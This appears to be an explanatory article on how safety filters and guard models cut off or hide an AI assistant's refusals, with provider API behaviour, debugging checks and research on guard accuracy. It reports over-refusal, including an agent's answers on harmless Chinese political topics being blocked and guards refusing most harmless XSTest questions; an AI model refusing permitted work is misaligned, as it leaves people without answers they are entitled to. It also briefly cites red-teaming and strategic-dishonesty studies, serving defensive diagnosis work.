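# When safety filters break an AI assistant's refusal

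## How an assistant declines and where the answer can be lost

An AI assistant is a language model with other software around it, some of which is meant to keep harmful text out. Microsoft says the content filter in Azure, its cloud service, runs both the user's prompt and the model's reply through classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories of harm. An *input filter* checks the request before the model answers, and an *output filter* checks the model's text, either while the model is writing or before anyone sees the result. Some classifiers, called *guard models*, are themselves language models trained or prompted to label text as safe or unsafe.

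Developers also train the model itself to decline certain requests. When it does so in its own words, the answer is a *model refusal*. In a *filter block*, separate software rejects the request or withholds the model's output.

A model can decline a request clearly and for good reason, and a filter can then remove all or part of the refusal. The user gets a blank, half a sentence or a server error, and cannot tell that the assistant declined. This is an *undelivered refusal*, meaning a correct decision to decline that does not reach the user in a form they can understand.

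### A message and a signal

A model's refusal is a message that can give a reason and offer something else instead. A filter block, by contrast, is a code in a field, an error or an empty string, which another program has to turn into a sentence people can read. *流式拒绝* ("Streaming refusals"), an older Chinese edition of Anthropic's documentation for its assistant, Claude, warns developers that a block includes no refusal message and that they must supply one. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a block now comes with a policy category and a readable explanation, though both are empty when the block fits no named category.

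How often each kind of refusal occurs depends on the product. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) counted the two kinds separately for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 in *UniSAFE*, a set of 6,802 test cases for models that handle both text and images. GPT-5 refused more overall, and on tasks with a text answer it mostly did so in words. Gemini 2.5's refusals were mostly errors or missing output. When the task was to produce an image, neither model declined in words, and every refusal came from the system. An overall refusal rate would not have shown whether users got an explanation or an error. Both models are old by now, and their successors may behave differently.

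Developers can also misread the stop reason, the field that records why generation ended. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes "refusal" as the stop reason for classifier blocks, while a model's own refusal appears as an ordinary text response. But according to another Anthropic guide, on the model Claude Fable 5, both kinds of refusal have that stop reason. A developer who uses the field to count refusals may therefore be counting only classifier blocks or a mixture of both kinds.

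Providers add filters to models already trained to refuse harmful requests, because a missed refusal does more harm as models grow more capable. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and also added automated monitors. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the skills that help defenders find weaknesses in software also help attackers. Anthropic's stated worry for Fable 5 is large-scale cyberattacks and bioweapons, and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the blocking safeguards as "intentionally broad". A filter is also easier to change than a model. Anthropic updated its biology classifier for Fable 5 in August 2026, when the model was already in use.

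Broad filters produce false positives, which are harmless texts labeled as harmful. A refusal is harmless but can be mislabeled this way because it often names what the assistant is declining to provide.

### From the request to the screen

Suppose an employee asks her company's assistant, which can read the staff directory, for the home address of a colleague, Priya, because she wants to send a card. The assistant should decline to give it.

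The application handles the request first. It adds its own instructions, and perhaps the files that the question seems to need, and it may run its own checks. The office chat program Slack, for example, has guardrails (a common word for such filters and rules) in addition to the safety measures built into the underlying model, and may use them to modify or block a request or an answer. Administrators can make the content filters stricter or looser. If the application blocks a request before the model receives it, the application has to produce the reply some other way. In most cases, Slack provides an AI-generated response. If someone asks Slackbot, its assistant, to name their most unproductive colleague, Slackbot replies that it can't answer and may suggest asking something else.

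The input filter comes next, and either the provider or the business that rents the model controls it. On Amazon's cloud, AWS checks the input against all the configured policies in parallel. If it finds a violation, it sends the application a preset message and discards the model's work. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers on that model check everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can cause a block. In the example, Priya's directory entry could trigger the filter even if the question did not.

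Suppose the request passes. The model writes: "I can't give out Priya's home address. If you leave the card with the HR team, they can post it for you." Nothing marks this reply as a refusal, so the surrounding software sends it to the output filter like any other answer.

The output filter in the example looks for personal data. It matches a name next to the words "home address", labels the first sentence as a leak and deletes it, although the sentence contains no address.

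Services respond to such a match in several ways. AWS can overwrite the reply with a preset message or mask the sensitive part. Its *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* shows the mask as a tag such as {NAME} and describes a third setting that only reports what the filter found. (Masking the name would have done little damage here, since "I can't give out {NAME}'s home address" is still a refusal.) Google has a filter for sensitive personal information that its customers cannot configure. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, a filter that blocks a response clears the content and gives the model no feedback. The model is therefore not prompted to rephrase.

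Some companies also place a gateway, a relay with its own filters, between the application and the model. The gateway from the software company Redpanda holds each batch of text until the guardrail allows it. If the guardrail blocks a later batch, the gateway replaces it with a preset message and ends the stream, but does not retract the batches it has already sent.

The provider's API, the channel through which other programs call the model, then packs up whatever is left. Providers do this differently:

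- Anthropic returns a successful response with the stop reason in its own field, and with empty content if the block came before any output.
- Azure, in Microsoft's description, returns either an error or a response whose stop reason names the content filter.
- In Google's Gemini API the whole call fails with an error, according to Google's *Safety settings*, and the blocked content does not come back.
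- OpenAI can send an error in the middle of a stream, as OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns organisations that have opted out of data retention.

An application that watches only for errors will take the first of these for an answer.

An *agent pipeline* may sit between the API and the screen. This is a program, often built on a ready-made framework, that calls a model repeatedly, runs the tools the model selects (such as a directory search) and feeds the results back. The pipeline adds places where a filter can block content, and Microsoft lists four for its agents: the user's input, the agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response, and the final output. If a developer gives the agent its own filters, they override the model's, so an auditor who checks only the model's settings will miss the filters in effect.

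Frameworks also rename stop reasons. Inspect, the testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute, reports Anthropic's "refusal" as "content_filter" with the details attached, according to UK AISI's documentation. Frameworks can also make a refusal hard to notice. Developers who used Anthropic's own agent toolkit once had to turn on partial streaming and search the events one by one to find a refusal. Anthropic says the final result message now includes the stop reason.

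The interface comes last and can show only what the other components have left. The employee reads, "If you leave the card with the HR team, they can post it for you." The reply is friendly, but she can't tell whether the assistant looked for the address and failed to find it, so she asks again.

### What the user sees instead

The same refusal would have been lost in other ways if the settings along the route had been different. The screens in this table are invented, like the example.

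| Form | What the employee sees | What she may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | An empty reply | The app has frozen |
| A fragment | "I can't give out Pri" | The connection dropped |
| A generic error | "Something went wrong. Please try again." | Trying again will help |
| A stock phrase | "This content violates our policy." | She is in trouble for asking |
| A false value | "Home address: none on file" | The company has no address for Priya |
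| A silent change of model | "I couldn't find that," from a second model | Her usual assistant searched and found nothing |

The documentation behind these forms is uneven. The first two appear in Anthropic's sample responses, one with an empty content field and another with only the text "Hello.." left. Anthropic tells developers to treat such partial output as incomplete and discard it, which works only if the program can tell that the text is partial. In a user's report on Microsoft's forum, *Why does the chat completion API response stop early*, Eley (2024) described answers that broke off early under a custom filter but had the stop reason for a normal ending. The answers were complete when the filter was in its default streaming mode. The problem seemed to arise only when the model drew on the customer's own data, and the report does not establish what, if anything, the filter had matched.

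Evidence of generic errors also comes mainly from users' reports. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a developer wanted a French chatbot to ask whether people preferred the formal or the informal "you". Azure returned a notice that its filtering system had withheld the content, with the label "Sexual (medium)". A polite refusal that tripped the same filter would be replaced by the same notice, though the text withheld here was not a refusal. An agent's user can learn even less. *Responses API with Deep Research with MCP Tool*, another user's report, describes a research run that ended as "incomplete" because of a content filter. The developer could find no detail on what had triggered it.

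*Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints*, from the documentation of the business software company Infor, includes an example of the stock phrase. Its sample response has "Blocked due to policy violation." in the field where the model's answer would normally appear. The response lists Claude as the model, although the filter had flagged the input and the token count is zero. An interface that prints the field will present the filter's phrase as Claude's.

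A program records a false value when it treats a missing answer as an answer. Anthropic tells developers that its bulk-processing service gives a refused request the status "succeeded". A program that saves the text of every succeeded result will save an empty string for the refused request. Hypothetically, it could then report that empty string as "none on file".

The silent change of model fits the definition least well, because the user still gets an answer. The answer comes from a *fallback model*, which receives the request after a filter on the first model has declined it. If nobody tells the user, the filter's decision is hidden and the reply appears to come from the first model. When OpenAI began to reroute suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2, only an early test version of its command-line program displayed a notice. OpenAI promised on its page to add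 the notice to other programs within days.

ChatGPT similarly switches emotional conversations to a model meant to handle them more carefully. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active when they asked. The news site The Decoder reported that the switch was obvious only to users who asked. Anthropic's own apps, by contrast, show a notice and label the reply with the model that wrote it. Developers who call Claude through the API have to build that notice themselves. After one fallback, later turns can go straight to the second model for about an hour without the marker that Anthropic adds at the point of a switch, so the program has to read the name of the responding model each time.

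### When the decision to decline is wrong

Over-refusal is a different fault, in which the assistant declines a request it should have met. For example, the employee asks for Priya's work extension, which all staff may see, and the assistant refuses. Better delivery of that refusal would at least let the employee know where she stood, but the decision would still be wrong. Correcting it requires changes to the model's training or the filter's settings. With an undelivered refusal, the decision can stay as it is, and the changes are needed in everything between the model and the screen.

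A single false positive can cause both over-refusal and an undelivered refusal. Suppose the employee asks for the work extension and the home address together. The model correctly gives her the extension and declines to give the address, but the output filter mislabels the sentence about the address and withholds the entire reply. The assistant as a whole has now over-refused by withholding the extension, and its refusal to give the address never reached her. A well-worded notice in place of the blank could tell her that the address is off limits, but she still wouldn't have the extension.

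## Finding which layer stopped the answer

The employee who asked for Priya's address reports a blank reply. The screen won't help the engineer much, because a filter, a failed search or an interface fault can each cause a blank. The engineer needs the response as the provider's API sent it, before any framework or interface changed it. If the application saved only the text it displayed, that response is lost, and the first fix may be to start logging it. The application should also store the request ID, which Anthropic asks developers to include when they contact support about a request that keeps failing.

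### Four checks, in order

With the raw response in hand, the engineer can work through four checks:

1. Read the HTTP status, the number a server returns to show whether a call succeeded. A status of 200 means success, and 400 or above means an error.
2. Read the stop reason.
3. Look at the content and see whether it is empty, broken off or complete.
4. Read the detail fields, where the provider may give a category of harm or a score.

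The HTTP status is the first field to check because a failed call may have none of the others, but it gives little information by itself. Anthropic returns a 400 error when a request fails input or copyright validation but a 200 status when a classifier blocks the answer, so a dashboard that counts only errors will miss classifier blocks.

The stop reason shows whether a filter or an ordinary limit cut off the answer. Suppose the reply breaks off at "I can't give out Pri". In Google's scheme, MAX_TOKENS would mean the answer reached the length limit set in the request, and raising that limit would fix it (a token is a unit of text, often part of a word). SAFETY, PROHIBITED_CONTENT, SPII (sensitive personal information) and RECITATION (text that may repeat an existing source) all mean that a filter acted.

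If the content is empty, the engineer also needs to know whether the model ever wrote a refusal, and the token counts can help. Anthropic's sample of a blocked request has 412 input tokens and no output tokens, which means the request was blocked before the model wrote anything, including a refusal. An output count above zero means the model had started to write. If a fallback model takes over a non-streaming request partway through an answer, the response leaves out what the first model wrote, but the usage record still includes those tokens.

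The detail fields come last because they are the least dependable. Anthropic warns that the wording of its explanations can change, so developers should display them rather than write code that searches them for particular phrases. Null values in these fields will not be filled in later.

If all four checks look normal and the raw response contains the whole refusal, the loss happened after the text left the provider, in a gateway, a framework or the interface. The engineer can compare the text at each of those points to find where it changes.

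If the provider did block the answer, the engineer next needs to find the text that set off the filter. They can resend the request several times, leaving out a different part each time, such as the earlier conversation, the staff directory entry or the application's own instructions. Earlier turns are a likely cause. Anthropic warns that a conversation will keep producing refusals until the developer removes or rephrases the turn that triggered the first one, so an employee who types "thanks anyway" after a blocked question could get another blank response.

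Resending a request can lead to penalties from some providers. According to OpenAI, an organisation that repeatedly sends GPT-5 high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, and it can lose access to the model if the requests continue, usually after seven days. It therefore makes sense to check the stored response first and resend the request only a few times.

### What each provider returns

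Providers report similar events in different fields, so a check written for one can miss blocks from another.

| Provider | Rejected request | Cut output | Model refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Status 200, stop reason "refusal", empty content | Status 200, stop reason "refusal", sometimes with partial text to discard | Ordinary text; on Claude Fable 5 the stop reason may also be "refusal" |
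| Google (cloud platform) | A block reason such as PROHIBITED_CONTENT in the prompt feedback | Stop reason such as SAFETY, PROHIBITED_CONTENT or SPII, with the content cleared | Ordinary text with the stop reason STOP |
| Microsoft Azure | An error | A stop reason that names the content filter | Ordinary text with a normal stop reason |
| OpenAI | A delay and then no text, or an error | An error in mid-stream in some cases | Ordinary text, or a separate refusal field in some JSON output |

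A refused batch item counts as "succeeded". Similarly, a refused turn in Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, can have the stop reason "end_turn", which elsewhere marks a normal ending. Anthropic tells developers to check both the stop reason and the details, and to treat the turn as refused if either contains "refusal". It also says it is gradually moving all refusals to the "refusal" stop reason, which may be why Fable 5 no longer separates the model's refusals from the classifier's.

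Anthropic's category can identify the cause. One of the five categories, "reasoning_extraction", usually means the developer's prompt asked the model to write out its private reasoning, for instance in a scratchpad section or a JSON field named "reasoning". The instruction may be in a tool description that the user never sees. In such cases, Anthropic advises developers to change the prompt and recommends no fallback model.

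Anthropic's billing gives a weaker clue to whether a block was a mistake. When a block comes before any output, the company charges for it only in the categories for biology, competing AI models and reasoning extraction, where it has measured low volumes of false positives as of September 2026. It does not charge in the cyber and general categories. A cyber block on an innocent request might therefore deserve suspicion sooner than a block in one of the charged categories. But a low volume of false positives doesn't imply a low rate, because a filter that seldom blocks anything produces few false positives even if most of its blocks are wrong.

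Google reports a rejected prompt in a separate field, and its sample response for one contains no answer, so code that goes straight to the answer's stop reason will find nothing to read. When a configurable filter blocks an answer, the response includes a score for each category of harm that an engineer can use to find the threshold to examine. In Google's sample, "dangerous content" has a probability score of 0.95 and is marked as the cause of the block, while the other three categories score below 0.25.

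Responses don't always include the filter scores. Google says the configurable filters are off by default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, and a filter set to "off" returns no scores. A SAFETY stop on one of these models would suggest that someone had turned the filter on. However, Google's instructions for direct web calls list a stricter threshold as the default, so an application should set the threshold itself rather than rely on either statement.

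These codes belong to Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. On the other Gemini API, a block makes the whole call fail, so an engineer has to know which service the application uses. The platform clears the content of a blocked answer, and in Google's sample code, printing the answer's text then produces the word "None". If an interface displayed that word, the employee who asked for Priya's address could think the directory has no address for her.

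On Azure, the error indicates that the prompt was blocked, and the stop reason indicates that the output was. The engineer should confirm this with a test prompt, because Microsoft's *Work with OpenAI content filtering in a .NET app* notes that differences in API configuration and application design can affect the filtering. The tutorial, written for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, also shows that Azure rates text it lets through. Its sample prompt passes the filter in all four harm categories but is rated "low" for hate and violence and "safe" for the other two. Logging these ratings for successful requests can reveal ordinary questions that keep scoring just below the threshold and may be blocked after a small change in wording or settings.

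OpenAI's checks can also stop an answer because of the user's history, which can't be seen in the text of the request. When OpenAI suspects a violation, it may hold back a streamed answer while it runs more checks. If the answer fails them, the request stops and no text appears. A slow start followed by a blank is therefore a reason to suspect a filter, although a network fault can look the same to the user.

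When OpenAI is confident that a user has committed a violation, it blocks their safety identifier, a code that an application can attach to each end user's requests. Every later GPT-5 request with that code gets an "identifier blocked" error, and OpenAI cannot currently unblock individual identifiers. The current enforcement concerns risky activity in biology and chemistry, so asking for a colleague's address is unlikely to trigger a block, but a user who was already blocked would get the same error when asking for it. If a developer sends the same code for every employee, one person's violation could lock out the whole company.

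### How wrappers change the signal

Many applications don't read these fields directly. They use a wrapper, a library that gives different providers' models a common interface, and the wrapper has to translate each provider's codes into its own.

Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building agents, can raise an error when a filter stops a response. According to Pydantic's *Raise Content Filter Error*, it does so by default only if the response is empty. If any text comes back with the filter's stop reason, the framework passes that text on as ordinary output. The employee would then receive "I can't give out Pri" as a finished answer, and the application would record no error.

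Developers can change this with an option that raises the error for every filtered response. That catches the fragments, but it can also catch complete, clear refusals. In Pydantic's own example, the model responds "I cannot help with that", and the option turns this into an error about a content filter. If the application then displayed a generic failure message, users would not see the refusal that the default setting would have delivered.

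The application can recover the original response from the error, but telling a complete refusal from a fragment is still difficult. A final full stop is poor evidence that the refusal is complete, because a block can fall between two sentences. Replacing the text with a prepared message that clearly says the assistant declined is safer than guessing, provided the log keeps the original.

The testing framework Inspect labels Claude's classifier refusals "content_filter", a name that also fits Azure's filter. Someone who searches mixed logs for that label will find blocks from several systems and may mistake them for blocks from one, unless the logs also record the provider.

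Wrappers may also retry before anyone sees a refusal. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, one of Inspect's built-in agents, deepagent, retries up to three times by default, while another, react, does not retry. Two agents running on the same model with the same filters can therefore show different refusal rates. Inspect also has an option to turn refusals into errors, but an agent program that catches all errors around its model calls can suppress these too, at least when it runs in the same process as Inspect.

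### An agent that stopped in mid-sentence

When the only evidence is a vague error, it is hard to tell which layer stopped the answer, as a case from February 2026 shows. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to break AI agents in a live laboratory setup. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, memory and chat channels. One agent, Quinn, used Kimi K2.5, a model trained and hosted by the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

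A researcher called Avery asked Quinn to look up the work of a colleague, Can Rager, who had studied how DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model, avoids forbidden topics. Rager placed a few words, such as "I know that", in the model's reasoning so that the model would continue from them. Quinn searched the web and wrote an orderly summary in English of who Rager was, what he had published and how his technique worked. When it reached the findings, it wrote "When asked" and stopped. The transcript gives the stop reason as "error" and the message as "An unknown error occurred".

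Avery asked for help finding the error log, but Quinn returned to its findings about Rager. Avery then asked directly for help debugging the message, and Quinn again started to summarise the research. This answer went further than the first and stated that DeepSeek-R1 engaged in political censorship. It then broke off in the middle of a tag that marks a model's reasoning. Immediately after the break came a stock sentence in Chinese that declined to answer for now and suggested changing the topic. The same unknown error then appeared.

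The third break came when Avery asked about a news report that a Hong Kong court had jailed the media owner Jimmy Lai for 20 years. Quinn's reasoning listed the main facts of the case and began a section on what the prison sentence meant. It stopped at the words "Escalation of", with the same error and no visible answer.

Shapira and colleagues infer that Moonshot's API cut off the answers because of their subject. The pattern supports this, since all three breaks came on topics that are politically sensitive in China, and a model writing in English would be unlikely to switch to a stock Chinese refusal halfway through a tag. But the transcript doesn't include Moonshot's raw response, so it can't show whether Moonshot or OpenClaw wrote the error message, or which component added the Chinese sentence.

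Before the second break, Quinn's reasoning mentioned the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 and described the model as censoring itself, and the text continued, so whatever stopped the answer did not react to the first sensitive phrase. A filter that checks text in batches, or applies different rules to reasoning and answers, could behave like this. The reasoning tag could also have confused a program that separates reasoning from answers, but that would not explain the Chinese sentence or the break in the answer about Lai.

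Running the same prompts on Kimi K2.5 without Moonshot's API would have helped identify the cause. Anyone with enough hardware can do this because the model's weights are open. The API would be the likely cause if the answers were complete, and the model would be if the Chinese sentence appeared again. The case study reports no such test, but the web version of *Agents of Chaos* links to a chat log dated 10 February that another investigator could use as a starting point.

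Quinn's case only partly fits the definition of an undelivered refusal. An English-speaking user could not have understood the Chinese sentence, and the error hid the refusal. But the questions were harmless, so refusing to answer them was itself a mistake.

Asking the agent to debug itself made matters worse. The error message contained nothing that helped Quinn find the fault, and each time Quinn tried to explain the failure, it returned to the subject that had apparently caused the block. When chatting with an agent failed to solve a setup problem, Shapira and colleagues let a separate coding agent work directly on the machine, which was usually more successful. That approach may also work better here, because a person or program outside the blocked conversation can read the stored response without having to write about Tiananmen Square.

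### How researchers score a blocked answer

A benchmark, a fixed set of test items for comparing models, needs a score for every item, including those that get an empty response. An auditor who uses published results should check how the researchers scored empty responses, because that choice can make a filter's effect look like the model's own behavior.

UniSAFE counts both filter blocks and model refusals as safe outcomes. Lee and colleagues recorded a block when the service returned an error or no output. To find model refusals, they searched the first 20 characters of each answer for any of twelve phrases, such as "I cannot" and "I apologize", and they report that a manual check found no refusals missing from the list. That may hold for their data, but another model could open with "Priya's address is private", and the search would miss that refusal. The method would also fail to detect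 that some refusals were cut off. The 20-character fragment "I can't give out Pri" contains one of the phrases, so it would count as a model refusal even though the user never saw the rest.

In *Harm or Humor*, Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026) asked models to label jokes as harmful or safe, using about 3,000 texts, 6,000 images and 1,200 videos. When a commercial model returned an empty or blocked response, they recorded its answer as "harmful", so that leaving out items it found difficult wouldn't inflate its score. The drawback is that such a response counts as correct if the joke was harmful and as a mistake if it was safe, even though the model never gave a judgement.

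Blanks were rare, ranging from 0.03% of items for GPT-4o on text to 0.50% for Gemini 3 Pro on video. In its main discussion, the paper still partly attributes Gemini 3 Pro's poor scores to the blanks, but in its appendix it says they made no material difference.

The results support the appendix's account. Gemini 3 Pro returned 18 blanks on the 6,005 images, which could have lowered its overall accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, but it trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 5 points on English images and 14 on Arabic ones. The blanks also can't explain its main weakness, a failure to spot harmful jokes. It caught only 10.5% of the English images whose harm was implied, against 33.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the scoring rule labelled every blank "harmful", which could only have raised that 10.5%.

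A test of ability can also penalise a blank answer. Inspect normally scores a refused task as zero, which, as UK AISI points out, is indistinguishable from a real failure. A model with a broad cyber filter could therefore look bad at security work that it was never allowed to attempt. Inspect has a setting that marks refusals as errors instead, but by default the first error ends the whole evaluation, so the tester also has to set Inspect to continue after errors. The refusal setting can also apply to the model that grades the answers, in which case a refusal by the grader leaves a complete answer without a score.

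## Why safety filters stop safe answers

A safety filter scores what a text contains, so it can block a refusal even though the refusal withholds what the user asked for. This can happen because a helpful refusal usually names what it withholds and explains the danger. "I can't help with that" contains nothing for a filter to match, but "I can't help you make chlorine gas, which can kill anyone who breathes it" names a poison, mentions death and repeats the user's words.

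The closest evidence for this mechanism is a study by Hu, Wei and Atluri of Microsoft, *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026). Trained annotators rated 1,250 prompts, and the answers that GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 gave to them, for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The researchers then had GPT-5 rate the same prompts and answers, using a rubric built from the public definitions of Azure's harm categories, and compared its ratings with the annotators'.

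GPT-5 checked 1,250 answers against four categories, making 5,000 decisions. In 233 of them, it flagged text that the annotators considered safe. The main cause in 143 of these cases was vocabulary, where a harmless answer mentioned something close to harm, offered crisis support, or used the language of refusal, romance or violence. Nearly all the rest were educational, medical, historical or fictional passages.

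These figures support the mechanism but don't show how often it affects refusals. The group of 143 includes refusals, crisis advice and love scenes, which the paper doesn't count separately. Two language models sorted the errors by cause and agreed on 81% of them, so the boundaries between the groups are rough. GPT-5 with a rubric also differs from the filter that runs in Azure.

Only 23% of GPT-5's flags on answers were correct, against 82% of its flags on prompts. That looks like a collapse in quality, but much of the gap comes from how rare harmful answers were. The annotators found harm in 17.1% of the decisions on prompts and 2.9% of those on answers. Among the safe cases, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 4% for prompts and 5% for answers, which is nearly the same rate. (It did get worse at catching real harm, finding 48% of it in answers and 92% in prompts.)

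When an assistant's model refuses reliably, unsafe answers are rare, so even a fairly accurate output filter will make most of its blocks by mistake. In the self-harm category, an extreme case, 43 of the 50 answers GPT-5 flagged were safe.

Training a model to write better refusals may make the problem worse, because those refusals give the filter more words to match. Hu and colleagues also had annotators score how well each answer addressed its prompt. "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request" got the lowest score. A refusal got the highest score only if it explained why it was declining that particular request and offered a safe alternative.

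More precise instructions to the filter may not help much. When Hu and colleagues added labelled examples to GPT-5's rubric, the share of correct flags on answers rose to 26% at best, averaged over three sets of examples. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) similarly reports that models sometimes blocked requests that only mentioned a harmful procedure, although the rule in their instructions did not cover such requests.

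### One refusal, four filters

Whether a filter stops a refusal also depends on which text it receives. Suppose a user asks how to make chlorine gas from cleaning products, and the model writes: "I can't explain how to make chlorine gas. It can kill anyone who breathes it. If you've already mixed cleaning products, leave the room and call emergency services."

The results in this table are illustrative.

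| What the filter checks | What it has to go on | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords in the answer | "chlorine gas" and "kill" | Block |
| The answer alone | A text about a poison that gives no method | Pass or block, depending on the classifier |
| The prompt alone | A request for a poison | Block, whatever the model would have written |
| The prompt and the answer | A harmful request and a reply that declines it | Pass, unless the request dominates the score |

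A keyword filter is fast and predictable, but it ignores grammar, so it treats "I can't explain how to make" and "here is how to make" the same way. Exempting any answer that contains "I can't" would be a poor fix. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) includes an answer that opens with a refusal and then gives harmful content. It also includes harmless answers that the exemption would miss because they contain no refusal phrase.

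A classifier that reads the whole answer can learn to recognize a refusal, but it still has to infer the question, and some answers are unclear without it. For example, "Yes, the second one" could refer to a paint color or a poison. Harmful-sounding text can also mislead the classifier. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found that judges of model output rated deliberately useless instructions as harmful.

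A prompt filter never receives the model's answer, so it gives the chlorine question the same score whether the model would comply or refuse. These filters have become better at ignoring words that only sound dangerous. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a guard that wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of questions such as how to "kill" a computer process. But the chlorine question really is a request for a poison, so even a perfect prompt filter would block it, and the user would not get the model's advice to leave the room.

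A filter can block a safe answer even when it sees both the prompt and the answer. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compared how open-weight models refuse in English and Somali, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 800 pairs of harmful prompts and answers. Claude's safety layer blocked 34 of the pairs, so a native speaker labelled them by hand. Fourteen of the answers were refusals, 17 were too unclear to score, and only three complied with the request.

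A safety layer blocked at least 14 refusals, probably because of the harmful prompt that came with each one, though the results can't confirm this. The results also don't show how often refusals are blocked, because the 14 are counted out of the blocked prompt-answer pairs, not out of all the refusals in the set.

### What researchers have measured on refusals

An auditor would want to compare the share of genuine refusals that a guard labels as harmful with the share of harmless, compliant answers it labels as harmful. That requires a dataset with separate labels for harm and refusal. *WildGuard* (2024) introduced one such dataset, with about 92,000 labelled examples for three tasks: detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. Its test set has 1,725 prompt-response pairs, of which 1,688 carry all three labels.

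In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited the training examples and found that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled "unharmful". In a second training set, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled "harmful". Guards trained on this data should learn that refusals are safe, which is what an assistant's developer wants.

Feng and colleagues found that several guards treat refusal wording as a sign of safety even when harmful content accompanies it, and that smaller guards generally do this more. So a developer can't protect refusals simply by passing every answer that sounds like one. Two guards relied on the wording much less. They were trained on Aegis2, a more varied collection, or on data derived from it. Aegis2's makers had added 5,200 synthetic safe answers, including plain refusals and answers that offer other help, explain the harm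 or change the direction of the conversation.

The audit also tested how well five guards recognise refusals. They identified 98.0% to 99.6% of the refusals in the WildGuard test set, but also misclassified 10% to 19% of compliant answers as refusals. Guards of this kind label refusal and harm separately, so a guard that recognises 98% of refusals may still label some of them harmful. These detection rates therefore don't show how many refusals would reach a user.

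Neither Hu and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues report in their main results how often a guard labels refusals harmful, which is the rate the auditor needs. Other researchers may have published it. An auditor can also calculate it for a particular guard by running the guard on the refusals in WildGuard's test set and counting how many it labels harmful.

A guard model's general false-positive rate doesn't show how often it wrongly flags refusals. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, on four sets of responses. The guard wrongly flagged 3.5% of the safe responses in one set and 35.3% in another. Because the rate varies so much between datasets and the paper doesn't report refusals separately, these figures could overstate or understate the risk to a refusal.

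### A guard that judges what the model is about to say

Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, argue that safety filters block too much because they judge the request and ignore the model's response. They collected 2,694 questions for models that take both text and images, of which 2,194 were harmful. Five language models classified the answers by majority vote. The tested model had refused 578 of the harmful questions and answered 269 with a warning or general legal information. An input filter that caught every harmful question would have stopped all 847 of these safe replies, or 39% of the answers to harmful questions. This share depends on the questions chosen, so it can't be used to estimate the share in ordinary use.

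Li and Zhan built a guard called OutGuard, which doesn't read the finished text. It uses the model's hidden states, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes and writes each token. It works in three steps:

1. At each layer of the model, a small classifier weighs the tokens by how much they seem to matter and scores the answer as a whole.
2. Li and Zhan keep only the layers whose classifiers did well on validation data.
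3. Those classifiers vote, and the majority decides whether the answer goes out.

In the training data, refusals and warnings are labeled safe, as are ordinary answers to harmless questions. An answer is labeled unsafe only if it goes along with a harmful request. The refusal to explain chlorine gas would therefore be labeled safe, even though the question is harmful.

On the main test set, OutGuard blocked 7.5% of the safe cases with the model LLaVA 1.6 and 6.3% with Qwen 3.5. It missed 5.5% of the harmful cases with LLaVA and 1.2% with Qwen. An earlier guard, LoD, which also uses hidden states, originally blocked 63% of the safe cases with LLaVA. That fell to 11% after Li and Zhan retrained its classifier on their data and labels. This suggests that much of the improvement came from the data and labels, since most of the gain over the original LoD was possible without OutGuard's new design.

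The results were much weaker on unfamiliar material. On two datasets that OutGuard was not trained on, it blocked 21% of safe cases with LLaVA and 26% with Qwen. On the harmless questions in XSTest, its over-refusal rate was 58% with LLaVA and 63% with Qwen. The other guards did worse, at 71% to 100%, but a product that refused more than half of such questions would still be hard to use. Li and Zhan generated an image for each XSTest question, which may have made the questions harder than the text-only originals.

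OutGuard comes closer than a prompt filter to judging what an answer does, but the paper gives no separate error rate for refusals because it counts them together with warnings and ordinary answers. The method also needs access to the model's hidden states. Providers and anyone running an open-weight model have that access, but a business that uses a closed model through an API generally does not.

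### Where 970 prompts ended up

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, followed each prompt through a complete system. Jev is a model that answers a developer's question with a probability. The researchers placed it around Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and tested the system on 720 harmful prompts and the 250 harmless prompts from XSTest.

In the tiered version of the system, Jev first scored the prompt and blocked it immediately if the score was 0.90 or more. If the prompt scored below 0.30, the model answered and the user received the answer unchecked. For scores in between, the model answered and Jev scored the answer, blocking it at 0.50 or more.

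| Outcome | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | All | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev blocked the prompt | 661 | 1 | 662 | 68.2% |
| The model refused | 12 | 3 | 15 | 1.5% |
| Jev blocked the answer | 7 | 6 | 13 | 1.3% |
| The user got an answer | 40 | 240 | 280 | 28.9% |

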